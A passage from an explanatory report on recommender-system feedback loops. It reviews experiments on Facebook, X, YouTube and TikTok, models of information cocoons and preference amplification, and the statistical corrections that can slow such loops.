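- training favoured the recommendations because they changed people, and the change was not just a side effect of showing people what they already liked.

Russell asserts all of this without data. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his passage at length and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system could behave this way, but argues that current ones probably don't. Changing people is hard, according to the post, so any gain in predictability would be tiny compared with the gain from matching the tastes they already have. The post also objects that introducing someone to a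 new channel may make their next clicks more predictable without changing what they want. The experiments in this section mostly address the first two requirements. None tested whether people became more predictable. Whether a system has any incentive to change its users depends on how engineers train it.

### Ratings and beliefs in the laboratory

In experiments by Cosley and colleagues (2003) and Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), participants saw a predicted rating before giving their own. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the predictions, and participants' ratings shifted in the same direction, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

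Anchoring contaminates the training data, because the system logs a rating that its own prediction helped to produce. The resulting error doesn't necessarily grow. Suppose the app displays a rating one star too high, viewers move 30% of the way towards it, and the model learns only from their ratings. The next displayed rating is 0.3 stars too high and the one after that 0.09, so the error shrinks towards zero. It's also unclear whether the viewers liked the film more or only rated it higher.

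Giwon Bahg, Vladimir Sloutsky and Brandon Turner studied beliefs rather than ratings in an online experiment with 346 participants. According to SciTechDaily's *How Your Online Feed Gives You the Illusion of Knowing More*, participants had to learn to tell apart types of imaginary, crystal-like aliens, each with six features hidden behind grey boxes. One group had to look at every feature. Another group chose which boxes to open, while a personalisation algorithm encouraged them to keep looking at the same features by selecting the aliens they were most likely to explore.

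The participants with the algorithm looked at fewer features and often misclassified aliens they hadn't seen before. They were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. This is a feedback loop in which people's choices shaped what they saw next, and they formed false beliefs from the result. But in the comparison SciTechDaily describes, only one group could skip features, so that freedom, rather than the algorithm, may explain part of the difference. Participants also had no earlier beliefs about these aliens, and it is probably easier to give someone a first impression than to change a long-held opinion.

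### Turning the algorithm off

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues tested Facebook's and Instagram's ranking systems directly by removing them for some users around the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, they randomly gave some consenting users a feed with the newest posts first and left others with the usual ranking. Meta, which owns both platforms, collaborated on the study. According to UT Austin's Moody College's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject study designs only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the work rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

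The chronological feed substantially changed what people saw, and they spent much less time on the platforms. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) reports that politically like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of Facebook content in the chronological group and 53.7% in the other group, while sources from the opposing side supplied 18.7% and 20.7%. People in the chronological group saw about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but almost half as much uncivil content.

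People with chronological feeds hardly differed in their attitudes from people with ranked feeds. The main measure was affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party compared with warmth towards one's own. Cunningham puts the effect at less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. Guess and colleagues also found no significant differences in issue polarisation, news knowledge or turnout. They cautioned that three months might be too short, and that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked.

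In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a different problem: the comparison group didn't have Facebook's usual algorithm for the whole experiment. During that time, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Using separate data from Meta, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period when the changes could have had an effect.

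Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the 24% drop applied to their measure throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown only about 22% less. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the experiment began before the drop. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they didn't report that the ranking had changed partway through.

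The criticism probably matters less for the findings about attitudes. On average, participants answered the attitude surveys about a month and a half into the experiment, within days of the election, so changes made after the vote had little time to affect their answers. However, the exact timing of most of Meta's changes isn't public, so this can't be fully checked.

### Changing the mix of posts

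*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a companion experiment, run during the same three months, that kept a ranked feed but cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The cut had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, did the reverse by making recommendations more one-sided. They built a website resembling YouTube, filled it with recommendations collected from YouTube itself, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched or skipped an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then picked each further video from a menu of four.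 For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes and ended with a survey. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by assigning people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

The slanted menus changed which videos participants picked and how long they watched, but Liu and colleagues detected no substantial effect on participants' policy opinions, hostility towards the other side or trust in the media. The opening video did have some effect on people with moderate views, so the survey could detect persuasion. This is good evidence that a single evening of one-sided recommendations doesn't radicalise most people. Liu and colleagues say it doesn't rule out effects from long exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group.

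A feed's tone may matter more than its political balance. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank people's feeds on X without the company's help (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024 preprint; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four. The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

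Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of the trend in such feelings in the United States, but both estimates are imprecise.

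The experiment's results for anger also depended on when participants were surveyed. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 among people shown fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those shown more. The survey after the experiment found no significant emotional effect, so the change in mood was probably brief. The change in warmth was still present the day after the experiment ended, but nobody measured it after that. The study took place during the 2024 election campaign, among people whose feeds contained a lot of politics, and an outside researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from its size.

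For a feedback loop, it also matters whether engagement-based ranking would favour hostile political posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A system that maximised engagement might therefore show people more hostile posts mainly because it showed them more political posts overall.

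### Turning the algorithm on

Most people in the Facebook experiments had used a ranked feed for years. If the algorithm had already influenced them, switching it off for a few months might not have reversed the effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test switching the ranked feed on as well as off, because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

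The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Each column compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Measure | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
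| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect in the first column except the last is statistically significant, and none in the second column is. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. For example, 25.2% of people who switched to the ranked feed thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions about current issues may shift more quickly than political identities.

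Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they returned to the chronological feed. The researchers found that after seven weeks with the ranked feed, people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Switching off the ranked feed didn't significantly change whom its long-time users followed.

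This could explain why switching off ranking on Facebook had so little effect. The asymmetry also resembles hysteresis, but no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two columns describe different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. Philine Widmer, a co-author, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team hadn't expected the effects to be so clearly one-directional. The finding needs replication because it was unexpected and comes from comparing self-selected groups.

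X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for other users, and the change in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. This doesn't fit the filter-bubble theory, because a system that amplified each person's existing politics would have moved Democrats to the left. The experiment is better evidence that a feed can persuade some users, and that the accounts they follow can preserve the effect, than that the loop pushes everybody towards their own extreme.

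### What a few weeks cannot measure

Whether such shifts compound depends on the feedback strength, r, which is the ratio of each month's shift to the previous month's. For example, a feed might shift an attitude by 0.01 standard deviations in the first month and by 0.01 × r in the second.

| r | Total shift after 3 months | Total shift after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.60 |
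| 1.05 | 0.032 | 3.54 |

After five years, the first shift is negligible and the last is enormous. After three months, they differ by only 0.014, which is too little to detect in an experiment with a margin of error of 0.03. A single survey at the end of an experiment also gives only one total, which isn't enough to estimate r even with a tiny margin of error.

The experiments also did not test most of the feedback loop. Liu and colleagues based each menu on the last video, but their system did not learn from the viewer. Piccardi and colleagues' extension applied the same rule all week. Meta and X could keep updating their systems during the experiments, but a few thousand participants supply very little of the data used by a model that serves millions. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the study by Guess and colleagues also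 could not measure how ranking changes what people post. Huszár and colleagues' Twitter experiment had the same limitation.

Cunningham guessed that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the Facebook experiments measured, after allowing for longer exposure, effects on friends and family, and other differences. Twenty times 0.03 standard deviations is 0.6, more than half of the 1.1 by which affective polarisation rose in the United States over 40 years. An effect too small for the experiments to detect could still matter a great deal.

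But this calculation shows only what the experiments can't rule out. Results that fit all three rows of the table aren't evidence for the last one. Long-run effects can also be smaller than short-run ones, if people get used to a feed or lose interest in it. On Spotify, the effects of personalised podcast suggestions shrank quickly once the experiment ended.

Cunningham draws on evidence from outside these experiments to conclude that social media probably doesn't account for most of the increase in American polarisation. Polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan content, and other countries with social media have not seen a consistent rise. The last row of the table looks even less plausible for polarisation, since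 it implies a five-year shift about three times as large as the whole American increase over 40 years. These trends concern only one political attitude, so they don't show whether years of recommendations change people's tastes in music, food or entertainment.

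## Did the loops in real platforms drift or jump?

The public evidence favours gradual drift. When researchers or companies have explained a sudden change on a platform, the cause has been a company's decision or a technical failure, and there is no good public evidence of a loop jumping to a new state by itself. This conclusion applies only to whole audiences, because individual feeds could jump quite often without affecting the averages that researchers publish.

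### What a jump produced by the loop would look like

A loop can in principle jump without anybody touching the ranking formula. In the invented rule for baking's share of Ana's feed, with a = 1.5 and 20% of exposure spread evenly, baking can settle at either 16% or 84%. Suppose it has settled at 16%, and creators then slowly make better baking videos. If c is the factor by which this improvement multiplies baking's weight, the part of the feed that the model controls gives baking a share of

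c·x^a / (c·x^a + (1 − x)^a)

The table follows baking's share as c slowly rises and then falls back.

| c | Where baking's share settles |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% |
| 1.10 | 19% |
| 1.19 | 23% |
| 1.21 | 86% |
| 1.00 again | 84% |

The first 10% improvement adds about 2 points to baking's share. Raising c from 1.19 to 1.21 adds more than 60 points, because the lower resting point disappears when c passes 1.2. When the improvement wears off, baking's share stays at the new level.

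On a real platform, researchers could look for the same signs:

- a sudden shift when the company has changed nothing;
- two stable states under the same settings;
- no return to the old state once the cause has gone.

Each sign can have other causes. Companies change their ranking often and announce few of the changes, so an outsider who sees a sudden shift can rarely rule out a ranking change. News can also suddenly change what people watch.

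Different outcomes under the same settings aren't necessarily separate stable states. Music Lab's eight worlds ended with different hits, but in the urn model of early luck, any split between two songs can last. Evidence for separate stable states would need to show that outcomes cluster around a few values and that a platform returns to its own value after a small push.

If a system doesn't return to its earlier state, part of the cause may still be present. In the experiment on X, for example, accounts that people had started to follow under the ranked feed would have stayed in their chronological feed.

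### A model with sharp transitions and data with a slow decline

*Human–AI adaptive dynamics drives the emergence of information cocoons* (Piao et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) predicts jumps. It combines records of what people watched and read with a model of how the loop narrows the information they see.

The main empirical result is that more than 57% of active users had lower entropy after a year of interactions, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*. That article puts the data at 570 million users. Another Tsinghua article, *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*, instead describes two datasets with more than 500 million records, one from a video service and one from Microsoft News. The difference matters because one user can supply hundreds of records, and records seem the safer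 reading.

If people's variety only fluctuated, with a rise as likely as a fall, about half of them would have lower entropy after a year, so 57% is less dramatic than it sounds. With this much data, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 50% and 57%, but the percentage doesn't show how much variety people lost. If 57 out of 100 people each lost 0.1 bits and the other 43 each gained 0.1, average entropy would fall by 0.014 bits. If the 57 each lost 0.5 bits and the others stayed the same, it would fall by 0.285 bits. The percentage also doesn't show how many people would have narrowed without a recommender.

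In the model, similarity-based matching offers people more of what they have already seen. Positive feedback, such as a like, strengthens this effect, while negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and random exploration by the user weaken it. Depending on the balance of these forces, the model ends up in one of three states: diversification, partial information cocoons or deep information cocoons. Piao and colleagues predict "critical transitions" between them.

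Those transitions come from simulations. The captions that Tsinghua University reproduces describe diagrams of the three states "in simulations initialized by the video and news datasets". The researchers started from real records and calculated which state followed from different model settings. Moving from one state to another in these diagrams requires changing a setting, for example by making the matching stronger. A year of falling entropy among real users doesn't show that such a transition occurred.

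The same decline could come from a loop slowly leading to a deep cocoon, from one about to level off, or from people narrowing their interests on their own. In the Tsinghua University article, Yong Li, who led the study, says that people start with topics such as celebrities, sports and animals, and that their access "is gradually limited" to a few of them.

A platform could test the model's prediction of a sharp transition by weakening similarity matching to a slightly different degree for each of several randomly chosen groups of users. It would then measure each group's entropy after several months. If the transition is sharp, two groups with nearly the same setting should have very different entropy. If entropy instead rises by similar amounts from group to group, the model's borders are probably sharper than the real ones.

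Li also says that people can struggle to leave a cocoon even when they give negative feedback and explore. This could happen because the cocoon is a stable state, but it could also happen in an ordinary feed where old behavior keeps influencing recommendations for a long time.

### When the company changes the formula

The best-known sudden changes on platforms can be dated because companies announced them. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking mainly by clicks and began to favour videos that kept people watching. Ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, which attracted viewers who then left. The company introduced the new target over several months, first in its suggestions and later in search. In 2016, its engineers still described expected watch time as the ranking target.

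This suddenly changed what the loop rewarded. A video that many people opened and abandoned lost much of its advantage, and creators gained a reason to hold viewers for longer. The episode is clear evidence that a company redirected a loop, but there is little evidence of what happened afterward. YouTube's public explanation was about viewing time, which doesn't show whether each person's viewing narrowed or whether attention became more concentrated.

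In January 2019, YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning videos that came close to breaking its rules. By the end of that year, it reported that Americans were spending less than half as much time as before watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube had described the change as gradual and had started with a small set of videos in the United States, so the speed of the fall partly reflects the company's timetable. YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline and did the measuring. It kept the policy, so nobody could observe whether the videos would have regained their audience without it.

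Facebook's ranking change of January 2018 shows how people outside the company can extend the effect of its decision. Facebook announced that its feed would give priority to "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends and relatives, over posts from publishers and brands. The change helped posts that provoked comments and shares. In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were adapting by posting more outrage and sensationalism. Some European parties had told the company that the new ranking pushed them towards more negative messages. Facebook denied that its ranking was the source of political division. It later softened part of the formula for posts about politics and health but kept the general approach.

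Here the loop includes the people who write posts. If angry posts get more comments, the feed shows more of them, and a party that sees this writes another angry post. The documents give good reason to think that some parties and publishers responded this way, since they told Facebook so. They are much weaker evidence of how much or how quickly the whole feed changed, because parties have their own reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone. The pattern also may not hold elsewhere, since hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts in the study that reranked them on X.

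A company can also start a change that the loop then multiplies, so it is misleading to ask only which of the two caused it. Suppose a new formula directly takes 2 percentage points from chess's share of all views and remains in force. The table shows the total loss for different feedback strengths, r.

| r | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 4 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
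| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 9.3 | grows until something else stops it |

The rows are identical at the end of the first round. With no feedback, chess loses only 2 points, all at once. At 0.9, it eventually loses 20 points, 2 from the formula and 18 from the loop. Most of that loss comes slowly. At 1.1, the loop is past its threshold, but for the first few rounds chess's decline looks much like the decline at 0.9.

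Weekly figures from before and after a dated change could therefore help separate the company's effect from the loop's. If a measure drops and then stays level, the change to the formula caused nearly all of the drop. If it keeps moving for months while the formula stays the same, the loop may be adding to the change, provided that news, new competitors and further adjustments can't explain it. YouTube's public total for 2019 isn't enough to estimate r, because the company was still extending the policy it covers. Nor are the accounts of parties' tactics at Facebook, which contain no weekly figures for the feed.

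### TikTok after its change of ownership

The break-up of TikTok seemed to offer a cleaner test, because researchers knew when it would happen. On 22 January 2026, TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture with mostly American investors. ByteDance, the Chinese company that built the app, kept a minority stake and licensed its algorithm to the venture. The venture would "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US user data, according to an announcement on the website of Silver Lake, one of the investors. The Independent's *What to know about the deal to keep TikTok in US* predicted that this would cause at least subtle changes in people's feeds.

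Retraining of this kind changes the loop but does not restart it. If the new model is trained on Americans' records from before the sale, it learns from their responses to videos that the old model chose, so any narrowing that the old loop caused in the US data could carry over. Clicks by users in other countries had helped train the recommendations that Americans saw, and that direct influence would end.

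Within days, users accused the new owners of suppressing political videos, including posts about immigration raids, the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) reports how eight academics checked the claims. They counted public posts from 1 to 29 January that contained certain keywords, and compared political terms with neutral ones such as "recipe" and "oscar".

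The number of posts fell to almost zero for every keyword on 25 January. A ranking change aimed at politics should not have affected posts about recipes, and a ranking change wouldn't by itself stop people from uploading. The drop coincided with a server outage that TikTok had reported that morning, during a winter storm that cut power in several states. Mentions of the immigration agency and of the Minneapolis shootings recovered about 24 hours later. Views also fell sharply and then began to recover.

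This jump was real, but the loop didn't cause it, and posting returned to normal when the cause went away. The outage came three days after the sale, so anyone with data only on political posts could easily have blamed the new owners.

The academics could not examine individual For You feeds, where the effects of retraining would be most visible. They also could not rule out that TikTok had hidden a small number of posts. According to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), a TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed since the takeover. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the academics, replied that TikTok could say almost anything about its algorithm and "we can't verify it". He thought outsiders could notice a massive change, such as the disappearance of all political content, but would find subtle changes nearly impossible to detect.

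The missing information includes the date of the retraining. On 29 May, more than four months after the sale, US Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained in a letter to the venture that it had published no timeline or status report. He asked whether it would retrain all or only parts of the core system, and whether it would train on people's behaviour or only their profile data. Outsiders can't compare feeds immediately before and after the switch until they know when the new model went live.

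For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 audit experiments with simulated users. Repeating those experiments now could show whether the partisan balance of TikTok's recommendations has changed since 2024, but not whether retraining was responsible, because the political news and the supply of videos have changed too. Running the same accounts every week throughout the retraining would be more informative, since a jump caused by the new model should appear in all of them at once.

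### Rabbit holes and the way out

*EU tells TikTok to fix ‘harmful’ For You feed, threatens fines* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of leading users "down rabbit holes they cannot easily escape from". The difficulty of escaping sounds like hysteresis. According to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026), the Commission argues that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about dieting or body image, the algorithm treats this as interest and recommends more of them. The Commission also argues that TikTok's "diversified" recommendations don't reduce repetition enough, and that the "Not Interested" button may fail to change the feed because the algorithm gives watch time more weight than the user's stated wish.

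The Commission's findings are preliminary, and TikTok rejects them as "fundamentally inaccurate". The company can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Even if the Commission is right about the button, the problem it describes isn't necessarily hysteresis. Suppose Carla presses "Not Interested" on a dieting video but watches the next one to the end. The system gets one signal against dieting videos and one for them, and gives more weight to the second. It keeps recommending them because she is still watching them. This would be hysteresis only if the recommendations continued long after she had stopped.

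That distinction affects the remedy. The Commission suggests, among other changes, no longer using watch time as a signal for recommendations, which would come close to reversing YouTube's 2012 decision. If Carla's viewing maintains her feed, changing the signals could change what she sees fairly quickly. If the feed has a second stable state, the company might have to change the signals much more, or reset the feed.

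*When 'For You' Isn't For You* copies accounts, a method that could tell these cases apart. It works on TikTok's mobile app, whereas earlier audits mostly used the website. Researchers could give one account a month of dieting videos and then copy it. One copy would keep watching the videos and the other would skip them all. A third account, with the same history except for the dieting videos, would show what the feed looks like without them. If the skipping account's feed came to match the third account's, the dieting phase would have had no lasting effect. If a gap remained after months of skipping, that would be evidence of hysteresis in the algorithm's half of the loop.

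The user's half of the loop is harder to test, because a program can skip every dieting video while a worried teenager may watch some of them. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* makes the related point that a button may change the feed enough for an audit to detect, but still less than users expect.

According to Deutschlandfunk's *Suchtgefahr* (2026), TikTok also offers a feed without personalised content, as EU law requires. As another simple test, a user could spend a month in that feed and then return to For You. If dieting videos immediately filled the screen again, that would show the system had kept her old profile, even though she had stopped adding to it.

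### What a yearly average can hide

The strongest objection to the conclusion that the loops drifted gradually is that most of the measurements could not have detected a jump. If 1,200 people each lose one bit of entropy over a year, they could all lose a twelfth of a bit every month, or a different 100 of them could lose the whole bit each month while the others stay the same. The average would fall by the same amount each month in both cases.

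| | Everybody drifts | Everybody jumps, in different months |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy at the start | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Average after six months | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Average after a year | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |
| People at 1.5 bits after six months | 1,200 | 0 |

Average entropy falls along the same straight line in both cases. The cases differ only in the last row, where the people who jump are all at either 2 bits or 1 bit after six months. Comparing each person's entropy at the start and end of the year, as in the comparison that produced the 57%, can't distinguish the cases either, because everyone has lost exactly one bit in both.

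With weekly data for each user, a platform could look for such clusters, but it would still have to find out what caused the jumps. If Ben gets a puppy, his feed may fill with dog videos in a week, and his entropy may collapse because his life has changed rather than because the loop has passed a threshold. Later data would help tell these causes apart. If his feed becomes varied again when the novelty wears off, he had a temporary interest, but if the dog videos stay after his interest fades, the loop may be keeping his feed narrow.

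The time a feed takes to recover from a disturbance is another clue, and it can appear before any jump. With a feedback strength of 0.8, a small deviation halves in about three rounds of retraining, compared with about 34 rounds at 0.98. A loop approaching a threshold should therefore recover more and more slowly. After each World Cup, for example, a video app could measure how long football's share of viewing takes to fall halfway back to normal. If that time kept growing from one tournament to the next, it would be a reason to worry even without a jump. The platforms have the records to check this, but outsiders mostly don't. In October 2025, Ora de Sibiu notes, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data. Those data don't include the private viewing histories that this test would need.

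A loop that is already past its threshold can also change slowly, as the invented rule does at a = 1.02, so the evidence for drift mainly shows how fast real loops change. To learn whether they will settle, researchers would need to see whether the changes shrink from year to year, as changes in concentration did in the shopping simulations, on a measure that isn't already near its limit.

None of this is evidence that jumps have happened. Hidden jumps in millions of individual feeds are possible, but so is a slow decline caused only by people settling into their habits, as happened with the MovieLens users who ignored recommendations. Drift is the better-supported description for whole platforms, because a sudden change in everybody's feed would be hard to miss even with poor data, but whether individual feeds drifted or jumped is still an open question.

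## What slows or stops the loop?

An intervention can slow or stop the loop when the system picks items, when the user responds, when the platform logs the response or when the company retrains the model. Where it acts limits what it can prevent. For example, correcting the log can stop a model from overestimating Ana's interest in baking, but it can't stop baking videos from increasing that interest.

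| Step | Brakes that nobody designed | Designed brakes |
|---|---|---|
| The system picks items | new items | exploration, reranking, user controls |
| The user responds | boredom, leaving | |
| The platform logs the response | choices made without recommendations | weighting the log, causal adjustment |
| The company retrains the model | | slower updates |

### Boredom, outside choices and leaving

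If Ana gets bored and skips the fiftieth baking video, the next model lowers its estimate of her interest in baking videos. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2022) allows for this by letting a person's reaction to an action film depend on what they have already watched, though it doesn't measure boredom. Boredom slows the loop only if the system can detect it, so someone who lets dull videos play to the end keeps the loop going.

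New items give the system something else to show. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a growing catalogue could stop the runaway feedback, provided the recommender used the new items.

Users add variety to the log when they choose items without recommendations. In Xu and colleagues' model, the system recommends only kinds of item that appear in a user's recent history. If a user takes only recommendations, her history eventually contains a single kind and stays that way. Suppose Ana's history is all baking, but she ignores the recommendations 20% of the time and then picks evenly among four channels, including baking. Her next video has a 0.2 × 0.75 = 15% chance of being something else, which would put another channel back in her feed. If she ignored the recommendations only 1% of the time, she would leave baking about once in 133 videos. Other channels could still return to her feed, but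 it would be narrow most of the time. Videos she watches on another site don't help unless the company records them.

When a user quits, the loop ends for that user but could get stronger for everyone else. If 60 viewers like baking, 40 like chess and half of the chess fans quit, baking fans go from 60% to 75% of the viewers supplying data.

### How matrix factorisation amplifies a preference

The loop slows less when a user's interest levels off than when the user gets bored. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) studied a user whose tastes respond less and less as they become stronger, and found that the loop still had no stable resting point.

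The recommender uses matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. It multiplies the user's list by the item's list entry by entry and adds the results to get a score, s, which the logistic function converts into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. Suppose each list has two numbers, one for "cosy" and one for "competitive". Ana's list is (0.6, 0.2) and a baking video's is (0.8, 0.1), so the score is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50 and the prediction is 62%.

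The model assumes that Ana's real chance of liking the video is further from 50% than the prediction:

real chance − predicted chance = γ · α · K · s · e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily recommendations influence her. K is a constant of about 2.33, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a positive score, α is the predicted chance of not liking the video. With γ = 0.5, the formula gives:

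| Score | Predicted chance | Real chance | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 79.4% | 17.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 84.6% | 11.5 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.6% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.002 |

The system's prediction was too low, so it adjusts Ana's list. If it showed her only this video, one full-sized update would change her list to about (0.74, 0.22) and raise the baking score to 0.61. The same update would raise the score of a knitting video with the list (0.7, 0) from 0.42 to 0.52, although Ana has never seen that video. Jiang and colleagues' model can't produce this spillover because it treats items as independent.

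Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the strength of a user's preferences, measured as the length of a vector, grows with every expected update if she starts with some preference and the items differ enough to cover every dimension of taste. Her preferences stay the same only if she is completely indifferent, and any preference at all moves her further from indifference. If the items' features are also uncorrelated and on the same scale, every non-zero score moves further from zero, so likes and dislikes both get stronger.

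The proof also relies on the gap always having the same sign as the score. Real boredom would reverse the sign at high scores, so the proof would fail. A quantity can also grow at every step and still stay below a limit, as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... never passes 2. The result holds for any learning rate, including rates that shrink fast enough to keep the total change finite, and the paper leaves the speed of divergence open. In simulations with a constant learning rate, the lists did keep growing, both with 100,000 invented items and with real film and music ratings.

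The team also simulated users who were drawn to a rare type of objectionable content. The chance that the system would recommend it kept rising even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Acceptable items that resembled it acted as a "bridge" to it, so deleting most of the objectionable items did not stop the loop.

### Slower updates, and what Facebook tested

Kalimeris and colleagues proposed making the system learn more slowly from each response. One of their schedules cuts the learning rate to half its initial value after 20 rounds, a third after 40, and so on. Over 200 rounds, the updates add up to about 59 full-sized ones instead of 200. In simulations, slower learning kept recommendations more varied. But the system would also take longer to adjust after Ana lost interest in baking.

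The team could not change the learning rate on Facebook's live video recommender, so their large experiment tested another way to slow the loop. They used a classifier to find people who saw borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed, in more than 25% of their videos over a week. For a treatment group of 37,000, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. A control group of the same size kept the usual ranking.

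The groups started with about the same exposure, and over three weeks the treatment group saw progressively less of this content than the control group. The treatment group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The widening gap could mean that the change weakened the loop, with fewer showings leading to fewer clicks and then to lower scores, but the experiment didn't isolate that mechanism. People may have interacted more because they disliked the nudity, rather than because their feeds became more varied. The result is good evidence that demoting one kind of video doesn't have to reduce engagement, but it provides little evidence about slower updates or whether anyone's tastes changed.

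### Correcting the log for what the system showed

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for uneven exposure by dividing each logged response by the probability that the system would show that item to that person. Suppose an app has 1,000 viewers, 200 of whom are chess fans. Half of the fans and 5% of the other viewers would click on a chess video. If everyone saw it, it would get 100 + 40 = 140 clicks, a rate of 14%.

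The app shows the video to each fan with probability 0.9 and to everyone else with probability 0.1. On average, 180 fans see it and 90 click, while 80 others see it and 4 click. The raw click rate is 94/260 = 36%, far too high for the whole audience. The weighted estimate is

(90/0.9 + 4/0.1) / 1,000 = (100 + 40) / 1,000 = 14%

The correction is exact on average, but it can be very noisy. If the app showed the video to non-fans with probability 0.01, only about eight would see it, and each of their clicks would count as 100, moving the estimate by 10 points. If the probability were zero, the app would have no non-fan clicks to weight, so the method needs some exploration.

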